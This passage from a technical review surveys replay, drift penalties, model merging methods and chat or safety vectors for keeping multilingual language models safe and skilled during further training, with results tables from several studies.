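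The smaller model still lost 9 points on C-Eval when 83% of its training text was Chinese or English, so the scores don't support the claim that a fivefold amount of replay almost eliminates forgetting. Its multilingual gain also fell from 4.0 points to 1.6. The run with more replay was five times as long, and its text came from Wikipedia and the web collection mC4 rather than from Qwen's own pretraining data. Either the longer training or the different text could have added to the losses.

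MoE-CT reduces the need for replay by keeping most of the original weights fixed. In each layer, it copies the feed-forward block, a large part of the network that processes each token separately, into several "experts". Training changes these copies, the token embeddings and the small components that combine the outputs. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = w\,h_{\text{experts}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

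where $w = 0.5$ gave the best balance. The model still forgot some Chinese and English, and it became more expensive to run, with the 7B version using 11 billion weights at a time. MoE-LPR, a related method, also adds experts to a frozen model.

### What carries over to safety training

Vu's, Aggarwal's and Li's teams did not test whether models refused harmful requests, and neither did Kotha and Liang (2026) in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. Their results still help explain how much replay a safety run might need. Vu's models learned one narrow task and mainly had to keep writing in languages they already knew, and 1% replayed text made a clear difference. Li's models trained on billions of tokens of new material, and even 83% replayed text did not preserve everything.

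Safety training is usually closer to the summarisation case, because the datasets are small and the answers are repetitive. A small share of replayed pretraining text will probably help a model keep replying in the user's language. Half a million tokens per language is less certain to protect the model's knowledge, because a random sample that small covers only a tiny part of it.

The benefit of replay also depends on how much the safety training damages the model's skills. Krasnodębska and colleagues' DPO runs barely lowered Global MMLU scores, so replay had almost nothing to repair. The SFT run that badly damaged Qwen2.5's Japanese in Qin and colleagues' study would be a better test. A developer could repeat such a run with and without 5% replay, keeping the number of safety examples the same, and compare attack success, over-refusal and skill in each language.

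Replay does not necessarily slow new learning, at least in small amounts. Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque and found that mixing in general web text raised its accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by 2%, or about ten more correct answers on a test of 500 questions. In their small-scale experiments, replay helped most when the target material had been rare in pretraining, and made little difference or hurt when that material had been common.

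### Drift penalties and the model's own outputs

A drift penalty keeps the model close to its starting point without adding any text. In reinforcement learning it usually takes the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an alignment prompt. If every prompt is in English, the penalty restrains the English answers directly, but it affects Thai only through the weights the two languages share. Replay can cover any language for which the developer has text. A penalty also requires a frozen copy of the model during training, which Aggarwal and colleagues ruled out as too expensive.

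The two methods almost coincide when the replayed text comes from the starting model. For text sampled freely from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average replay loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(z)\right] = H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of the starting model, is constant, so minimising the loss only reduces drift. Drift is zero before the first training step, so at that point the gradient from the replayed text is zero on average. Web text pushes the weights away from their starting values even then, because the model also learns whatever facts and errors the text contains. This may be why self-generated text can replace pretraining data so well.

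If applied to the wrong prompts, both approaches work against the changes the developer wants. Applying the penalty to harmful requests favours the old, unsafe answers, and so does replaying those answers. It therefore makes sense to generate replay data only from harmless prompts and to remove unsafe text before training.

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing the alignment data itself. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models. They found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and taught the new task at least as well, which they attribute to the model learning from its own outputs, not to the drift penalty. Outputs that only approximate the model's current ones may be enough, and using them would take less computation than generating fresh answers at every step.

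Their tasks were instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Multilingual results elsewhere are mixed. Self-distillation preserved knowledge in Qin and colleagues' work, but Tiny Aya (Zhang and colleagues) and Qwen3-4B (Dobler and colleagues) lost skill despite training on their own answers. Training a model on its own outputs keeps each change to the model small, but doesn't reward it for staying good at a language such as Swahili.

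### How replay fails

Raw text teaches a model to continue a passage, so too much of it can weaken instruction-following. The risk is greatest in languages with no instructions in the alignment data, where the replayed text may be the model's only training data during alignment. The model might then continue a Thai request with more Thai text instead of answering it. Adding some Thai instructions to the replayed text should help.

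Text in smaller languages is often of poor quality. Vu and colleagues warn that many passages in mC4 are labelled with the wrong language, and that this is especially common for low-resource languages. Replaying such text could train a model on the wrong language. But the replay set in the example above has only 244 passages per language, so a native speaker could check each language's passages in full.

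Developers who start from someone else's model rarely know what data it was pretrained on. Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama, a public imitation of an earlier Llama training mix, in place of Llama 3.1's unreleased data. A substitute can work well for general English and still miss most of what the model learned in a smaller language. Basque makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, so a random sample of five million tokens would contain fewer than 2,000 tokens of Basque. Developers therefore have to choose the languages deliberately. Where a language has no good text available, text generated by the starting model is the closest available record of what it had learned.

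## Merging a safety-tuned model with a general one

Unlike replay, which happens during training, merging combines finished checkpoints without further training. The checkpoints must have the same architecture, and they are usually trained from the same starting model so that a given weight plays a similar role in each. To balance safety with general skill, a developer can train one copy of a model on safety data and another on general instructions, then merge the two instead of training a single model on both.

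### Averaging a model with its earlier self

The simplest merge needs only one training run. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that produced InstructGPT. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the average is

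$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau, \qquad \tau = \theta - \theta_0$$

The difference $\tau$ is a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from. Averaging keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of every change that training made.

Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B. As training raised the model's reward, its scores in reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Every remedy the team tried gave up some reward to preserve skill. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the team replayed four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data. The team suspects that the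 replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned, since it was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The effect of averaging varied by layer. Averaging the lowest layers improved both reward and skill, so Lin and colleagues split the model into parts and gave each its own $\alpha$, which improved the trade-off further. Their evidence on multilingual retention is limited because they tested only one other language, French, and the model only had to read it.

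### Linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES

Merging a safety-tuned model $\theta_s$ with a general one $\theta_g$ involves two task vectors, $\tau_s$ and $\tau_g$. Linear averaging takes a weighted mean:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_s + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_g = \theta_0 + \alpha\tau_s + (1-\alpha)\tau_g$$

Merging with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves any weight change that is present in only one of the models. Where training moved a weight in opposite directions in the two models, the changes partly cancel.

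SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them and $t$ the share of the second model, then

$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_s + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_g$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the angle between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point is usually small. At 4 degrees and $t = 0.5$, SLERP multiplies each model's weights by 0.5003 instead of 0.5, so the result is almost the same as a plain average.

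TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) tries to stop the changes from cancelling. It has three steps:

1. **Trim:** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, for example the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign:** For each weight $j$, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total, $\gamma_j = \text{sign}\big(\sum_i \tau_{i,j}\big)$.
3. **Merge:** Average only the changes that have the elected sign.

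If $A_j$ is the set of models whose change to weight $j$ has the elected sign, the result is

$$\theta_j = \theta_{0,j} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i \in A_j} \tau_{i,j}$$

where $\lambda$ scales the merged change. Suppose the two models differ from their starting point in only two weights:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model's change | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| General model's change | −0.2 | 0.3 |
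| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TIES without trimming, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For the first weight, the changes add up to 0.2, so the elected sign is positive and TIES keeps only the 0.4. With two models, TIES keeps the larger change wherever the signs conflict. *SimMerge* (2026) states this two-model rule for the weights themselves instead of the changes.

TIES can also move the merged model further from the starting point than either parent. The combined length of the changes is 0.50 for the TIES merge, compared with 0.41 for the safety model, 0.36 for the general one, and 0.14 for the plain average. A smaller $\lambda$ would shorten the TIES change.

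DARE (drop and rescale) thins out each task vector before the merge. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability $p$ and divide the surviving ones by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau_j = \frac{(1-m_j)\,\tau_j}{1-p}, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

With $p = 0.5$, a change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, so its average stays at 0.4. DARE-TIES then applies TIES to the thinned vectors, which conflict in fewer places. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes from SFT with little effect on performance, because most were tiny (within 0.002) and redundant. Continued pretraining produces larger changes, around 0.03, and DARE no longer works on them.

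### Eight merges against one mixed run

Aakanksha and colleagues compared merging with data mixing in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian. They trained separate Aya 23 checkpoints on general data and on safety data, then merged them with all four methods, once after SFT and once after DPO. They tried contributions of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and compared the merged models with the model trained on the mix with 15% safety data.

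The table shows the fall in harmful replies and the win rate, both relative to the starting model.

| Model | SFT: fall in harmful replies | SFT: win rate | DPO: fall in harmful replies | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% mix | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
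| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |
| Safety parent alone | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

With DPO, SLERP merging beat training on mixed data by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 on win rate. TIES merging did 10.4 points better than mixing on harm but 7.4 points worse on win rate. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging outperforms mixing and that SLERP balances the two goals best.

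Merging's advantage in win rate is fairly convincing. Seven of the eight merges beat the mix, and SLERP's lead with DPO is about twice the margin of error. The advantage in safety is much weaker. After SFT, three of the four merges reduced harm less than the mix did. After DPO, three of the four reduced it more, but SLERP's 3.1-point lead is a relative figure, and the actual rates of harmful replies were about 14.2% for the mix and 13.2% for SLERP. With roughly 900 prompts in each of six languages, a 1-point gap could be noise.

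The merges compare less well with the safety parent than with the mix. After DPO, the safety parent reduced harm more than any of the merges and had a win rate of 75.0%. It beat the TIES merge on both measures and matched the linear merge on win rate. SLERP's win rate was 3 points higher, which is within the margin of error, but its rate of harmful replies was 13.2%, compared with 10.0% for the safety parent. On these two tests, a developer using DPO would have little reason to merge. The general parent may have contributed skills that the tests didn't cover, such as translation, where the 15% mix had done badly, but the team reports no translation scores for the merged models.

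Merging looks more useful after SFT. The SLERP merge had a win rate 7.8 points above the safety parent's, but it gave about 2 more harmful replies per 100 prompts. The linear merge had a higher win rate (76.0%) than both of its parents (70.0% and 64.8%). In all eight merges, however, the average reduction in harmful replies was between those of the two parents.

The comparison also favoured merging in two ways. The general parent had trained on twice as many general examples as the mix contained, and the team tried several merge settings but only one baseline mix. They describe no separate validation set, so choosing the best settings may have inflated the merged models' scores. A fairer test would give the mix the same data and try several proportions of safety examples.

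SLERP reduced harm by about 9 points more than linear averaging after both SFT and DPO. The geometry probably explains little of this difference, because SLERP's coefficients are too close to those of linear averaging and should produce a much smaller effect. But the team also varied the ratio of the two parent models by layer for every method except linear averaging, and this may be what helped, as in Lin and colleagues' work.

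### Gains and losses by language

Results varied widely between languages. This table gives the fall in harmful replies after DPO.

| Model | English | Hindi | Arabic | French | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% mix | 68.8% | 42.7% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| Linear merge | 33.4% | 46.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 61.1% |
| SLERP merge | 56.1% | 61.1% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 62.9% |
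| TIES merge | 59.7% | 61.5% | 69.4% | 58.2% | 66.2% | 75.5% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 53.2% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 62.6% |
| Safety parent alone | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 77.9% |

In English, all four merges protected the model less well than the mix did, after both DPO and SFT. The linear merge lost 35.4 points in English after DPO. (The paper's text gives 24.87, but the average in the main results agrees with the larger figure.) Hindi gained most from SLERP, at 18.4 points, and French gained 13.2. Merging thus made protection more even across languages, partly by weakening it in English. This reverses the usual pattern, in which testing in English hides damage in other languages.

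SLERP's small lead on harm after SFT came almost entirely from Hindi, where harmful replies fell by 65.1%, compared with 47.3% for the mix. On average across the other five languages, it did about 1 point worse than the mix. The Hindi result is also odd because the reductions for the two parent models were only 46.8% and 51.4%. A merge can in principle be safer than both parents, but each method was run only once, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

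Win rates were more consistent. After DPO, SLERP beat the mix in all six languages, by 4.5 to 9 points. TIES did no better than the mix in any of them and lost 14.5 points in English. After SFT, Hindi was the exception again. Three of the four merges had slightly lower win rates there than the mix, although all three had higher averages.

These win rates are the study's only evidence about multilingual retention, since the team didn't test the merged models' knowledge, maths, reply language or over-refusal.

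### Merging one model per language

Aakanksha and colleagues also merged models specialized by language instead of by purpose. They fine-tuned six copies of Aya 23 with SFT, each on data in a single language, 15% of it safety data, and merged them with TIES. They chose TIES because its result does not depend on the order of the models.

The merge of all six reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than the multilingual mix and raised the win rate by up to 3.8 points. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because the team says both approaches had the same data available. TIES also did much better here than when it merged the safety and general SFT models, where it reduced harm the least of all the methods.

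The way TIES elects signs may explain the contrast. Each of the six single-language models had learned to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, so their task vectors probably had matching signs for many of the changes that matter for safety. When only one of two parent models has trained on refusals, a larger change of opposite sign in the other can override what it learned. The team did not measure how often the signs matched, which would be a simple test of this explanation.

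Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved results further, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on win rate. The team sees this as a sign of interference between languages, but the gain could also reflect which languages they tested. The paper doesn't say how they calculated the averages. If they scored the smaller merge only on its own three languages, its average left out Hindi, where win rates were lowest in most of the other experiments.

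### Merging before or after DPO

A developer who plans to use both SFT and DPO can merge at either stage. With SLERP, the results were:

| Order of steps | Fall in harmful replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then merge | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT, DPO, then merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, merge, then DPO | 61.2% | 74.0% |

The team recommends merging first, then running DPO on the merged model. That order was slightly safer, with about 12.1% of replies harmful instead of 13.2%, but its win rate was 4 points lower, so neither order is clearly better. Merging first needs only one DPO run instead of two. The team doesn't report which preference data that run used, and a set with more safety examples could explain the lower rate of harmful replies.

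### How much weight to give the safety model

In another experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues varied the safety model's weight $\alpha$ in a linear merge. Raising it reduced both harm and the win rate. They report that a weight of 0.3 was enough to beat the 15% mix on safety, and that the merged model beat the mix on win rate at every weight.

This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which linear merges were less safe than the mix after both SFT and DPO. The paper doesn't state the safety weight used for those results. If 0.3 is enough to beat the mix, the weight must have been lower, and the only lower value the team searched was 0, which would return the general model. But the weight can't have been 0, because the linear merge reduced harm by 49.1% after SFT, while the general model reduced it by 41.4%.

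A rough calculation suggests that 0.3 is too low. If harm fell in proportion to the safety weight, the SFT merge's 49.1% would correspond to a weight of about 0.33, and matching the mix would take about 0.66. However, safety may not change linearly with the weight, and the two experiments may have used different checkpoints. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 0.3 threshold isn't reliable enough to reuse. Linear averaging might also have done better in the main comparison with a higher safety weight.

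A developer can try another merging weight without further training, so most of the effort goes into testing each merged model in every language. It makes sense to choose the weight on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

### A larger comparison of methods

In a different paper also called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested many more methods, though not in several languages. They used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. They compared merges of these models with three ways of mixing the data for a single training run. The best mix used Hummer, which measures how much the preference datasets conflict.

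The table shows some of the Llama 3 results. A higher OR-Bench score means fewer refusals of harmless requests, and the overall gain is the average of the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Model | Safety on harmful requests (SALAD-Bench) | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness parent | 90.3 | 58.9 | 9.7% |
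| Best data mix | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| DARE-TIES | 92.2 | 36.9 | 5.1% |
| TSVM | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

TSVM breaks each layer's task vector into its main directions and adjusts them so that directions from different models overlap less. RESM, the team's own method, also gives less influence to changes that look like noise and keeps a different number of directions in each layer. These two methods beat the best data mix on both Llama and Mistral, but most of the familiar merging methods did not. On Llama, one parent alone scored higher overall than the models merged with plain averaging, TIES or DARE-TIES, much as the safety parent had in the multilingual study.

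The team counts OR-Bench as half of harmlessness, so a model can score higher on harmlessness by refusing less. Most of RESM's gain on Llama came from OR-Bench. Its score on harmful requests fell from 91.2 to 89.9, while the best data mix raised it to 92.1. On Mistral, RESM beat the best mix on both tests, scoring 84.3 against 81.9 on harmful requests and 80.3 against 75.3 on OR-Bench. Merging can therefore reduce over-refusal, which the multilingual study didn't test, but it sometimes makes the model slightly less safe.

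The rankings also changed with the model. TIES was the weakest merge on Llama, but it did better than plain averaging on Mistral. A method's advantage on Aya 23, including SLERP's, may therefore not carry over to a new model.

### How an unsafe parent spoils a merge

Both models merged in the multilingual study were safer than the model they started from, but developers often merge with specialist models from elsewhere, which may have lost most of their safety training. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged two safety-trained chat models with such specialists. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and maths model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model.

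The specialist's task vector contains its new knowledge, but it also contains whatever changes weakened its refusals. If it is the sum of a skill part and an unsafe part, adding it to the chat model gives

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,(\tau_{\text{skill}} + \tau_{\text{unsafe}})$$

A single weight $\lambda$ scales both parts equally, so a developer who chooses $\lambda$ to maximise biology scores gets no warning that the refusals are disappearing.

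Hammoud and colleagues measured safety with 1,733 harmful prompts and an automatic judge, LLaMA-Guard-2. The automatic searches in the table use EvoMM, an evolutionary algorithm that samples many sets of merge weights, keeps the best and samples again near them.

| Model | Mistral pair: safe replies | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: safe replies | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
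| Chat model | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Specialist | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES, manual search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES, automatic search on specialist data | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES, automatic search with safety data added | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |

When the search used only specialist questions, the Mistral merge was less safe than either parent. A merge of three models did even worse, giving safe replies to only 49.1% of the prompts, although its parents scored 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0%. The team reports the merges with the best specialist accuracy, so the manual search may have passed over safer ones that were nearly as accurate.

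The proposed repair is to make safety part of the search. An uncensored model writes 1,000 harmful questions, the parent models answer them, and LLaMA-Guard-2 picks out the refusals. The specialists also write and answer 1,000 questions in their own fields. The algorithm then looks for merge weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{specialist}}$$

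where each term measures how poorly the merged model predicts the corresponding answers, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Raising it to 1 lowered the Llama merge's safety from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving its biology. Running the search for 200 steps instead of 100 raised safety to 97.3% but lowered biology accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%. The method doesn't need much data, since 200 questions of each kind gave 95.6%.

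The repair almost restored the Llama pair's safety but left the Mistral pair 13 points below its chat model. It also needs at least one safe parent model, because it discards any question that no parent refuses. The team didn't test over-refusal.

### AlignMerge

A later method restricts how the merged weights can move. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, call it AlignMerge. It starts from an instruction-tuned model $\theta_0$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

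$$\sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \delta - \tau_k \rVert_G^2 + \lambda_{\text{align}} \lVert P_A\,\delta \rVert_{F_A}^2 + \lambda_{\text{bud}} \max\big(0,\; A_{\min} - A(\theta_0 + \delta)\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to its parents. The matrix $G$ penalises differences more heavily where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the model's output. The second term penalises movement in the directions $P_A$ that most affect the model's behaviour on safety prompts, and $F_A$ measures how sensitive each direction is. The third term applies only if a safety score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum. This score measures how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

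In the two-weight example, suppose that only the first weight affects safety, with a penalty of 4 times its squared change, and that $G$ treats both weights equally. The average of (0.1, 0.1) then becomes (0.02, 0.1), so the penalty cuts the first weight's movement to a fifth and leaves the second's unchanged.

Roy and colleagues merged a safety-tuned model with specialists in five model families. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

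| Model | Toxic replies | Instruction-following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4% | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1% | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Specialists | 25.8% and 24.1% | 82.4 and 83.1 | 79.1 and 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Hammoud and colleagues' repair | 10.5% | 81.2 | 78.0 |
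| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 | 79.6 |

For each layer, SafeMerge keeps the specialist's change if it points in a similar direction to the safety model's change, and otherwise uses the safety model's change. In the two-weight example, the cosine between the two changes is −0.74, so they clearly conflict and SafeMerge would use the safety model's change.

The results support the earlier finding that ordinary merging dilutes safety. Plain averaging produced more than three times as many toxic replies as the safety-tuned model, while AlignMerge came much closer to that model's rate and kept most of the specialists' skill. Removing the second term raised the toxic rate to 14.7%, and removing the third raised it to 13.9%, so both seem to matter. In the other four families, AlignMerge averaged 8.9%, compared with 11.1% for Hammoud and colleagues' repair. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't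 report refusals of harmless requests.

The second term penalises any movement away from the starting model in the safety directions, including movement that would make the model safer. In the example, safety tuning moved the first weight by 0.4, and the penalty removes nearly all of that change. If the safety-tuned model is much safer than the starting model, it might be better to measure $\delta$ from the safety-tuned model.

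Neither Hammoud's nor Roy's team reports safety by language. Both methods use a set of safety prompts to determine what to protect, so with English prompts alone they would find the merge weights or directions that matter for English refusals. Those may overlap with the ones behind refusals in Hindi or Swahili, but Aakanksha and colleagues show that a merge can make a model safer in one language and less safe in another. For a multilingual model, the safety prompts should therefore cover every language the developer wants to protect, and the search should consider the worst result across languages as well as the average.

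## Merging language-specific models with aligned models

Fine-tuning a model mainly on one language produces a language expert, but it often makes the model less safe, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Developers can try to restore the expert's alignment by adding weight changes from an aligned model or by swapping in some of that model's layers. Adding weight changes from a language expert can also improve an aligned model in a language it handles badly.

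### How harmless training weakens refusals

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured the damage in nine languages. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 ordinary English prompts with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They tuned six small models separately in each language, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in both English and the tuning language.

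After it was tuned in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Testing only in English would have missed this, because tuning the model in other languages generally lowered its compliance with harmful English requests. The table shows compliance before and after tuning for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Tuning language | English requests | Requests in the tuning language |
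|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
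| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The direction of the change depended on the model and the language. Qwen3-0.6B's lower compliance is probably not a gain in safety, since the model also answered fewer harmless requests after tuning. Changes in scores on a short version of MMLU did not reliably predict changes in safety.

The team chose fairly aggressive training settings. With gentler settings, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. A smaller test of larger models, in English and Hindi only, also gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often with harmful English requests after tuning, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters generally complied less.

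### Adding a chat vector

Suppose a developer has a pretrained model $\theta_0$, an aligned chat model $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ built from it, and a language expert $\theta_{\text{lang}}$ also built from it. Adding both task vectors to the pretrained model gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_0) + b\,(\theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_0)$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much of each change to keep. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, set both to 1, which amounts to adding the whole alignment change to the expert. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and in some versions also ran SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples. GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10, and GPT-3.5 labelled unsafe replies to Chinese safety prompts.

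| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe: insults | Unsafe: discrimination | Unsafe: crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Chinese pretraining, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Chinese pretraining and SFT, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 chat model, then Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.46 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% |

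Adding the vector last worked better than starting from the chat model and training it on Chinese, probably because the Chinese training overwrote some of the alignment. The vector also preserved most of the model's English ability. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the chat model scored 7.91 on English questions, and the version with Chinese pretraining and SFT scored 1.64. The version with Chinese pretraining and the chat vector scored 7.04 in English. In Chinese it scored 6.58, slightly above the SFT version's 6.33.

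Huang and colleagues also argue that the vector preserved knowledge, citing a rise in accuracy on a Traditional Chinese exam from 25.9% to 26.9%. This is weak evidence because both scores are close to chance.

Adding the vector can also make a model reply in English. When the team added it to another model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, only 20.9% of the replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe replies to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. In a version that had already undergone Chinese SFT, halving the vector raised the share of Chinese replies from 48.1% to 100%, and the unsafe rate on insult prompts stayed at about 2%. An expert that already follows instructions in its own language seems to need less of the vector.

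### Restoring safety alone

A chat vector contains everything that alignment changed, including general helpfulness and a tendency to answer in English. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to isolate the safety part. Their method, RESTA (REstoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), takes the chat model's weights and subtracts those of a copy that has lost its safety training. The difference is a safety vector $\delta$.

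If later fine-tuning removed an amount $\lambda$ of that vector from an otherwise ideal model $\theta^{+}$, adding back an amount $\gamma$ gives

$$\theta = \theta^{+} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta$$

The loss cancels when $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$. A smaller $\gamma$ restores only part of the safety, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it was originally, which might increase over-refusal. The developer doesn't know $\lambda$ in advance, so they have to find a good $\gamma$ by testing.

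Bhardwaj and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.5 throughout. They fine-tuned separate versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and maths. On average across these versions and three safety tests, RESTA cut harmful replies from 18.6% to 5.1% after adapter training and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. It also reduced harmful replies on Chinese and Vietnamese versions of the team's own test, CATQA, although the vector came from English data. But the team had used some of the CATQA questions to compute the vector, so the other three tests are fairer.

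### Exchanging layers

Adding task vectors mixes two models in every layer. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, instead took whole layers from one model or the other. They wanted a model that could do maths in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese without maths training data in those languages. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths and others on general instructions in each language.

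Language training had mostly changed the layers nearest the input and output, while maths training had mostly changed the second half of the network. When the team restored the original weights in the first five and last two layers of a maths expert, its scores held up. Those layers could therefore come from the language expert. For a model with $L$ layers, numbered from the input, the merged layer is

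$$\theta_\ell = \begin{cases} \theta_\ell^{\text{lang}} & \text{if } \ell \le b \text{ or } \ell > L-u \\ \theta_\ell^{\text{maths}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the merge worked about equally well with anywhere from three to five of the lowest layers and up to two of the highest taken from the language expert. Languages the model knew less well tended to need more of the expert's layers. The team tried averaging the two experts' weights in a few layers at each boundary to smooth the transition between them, but found no clear benefit after such short training.

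On MGSM, the swapped models beat the separate experts and ordinary merges by 10% on average. In Swahili, they also beat models trained on Swahili and maths data together. These results suggested that a developer could combine one model's language layers with another's behaviour, though the experiments did not test safety.

### Adding Chichewa to an aligned model

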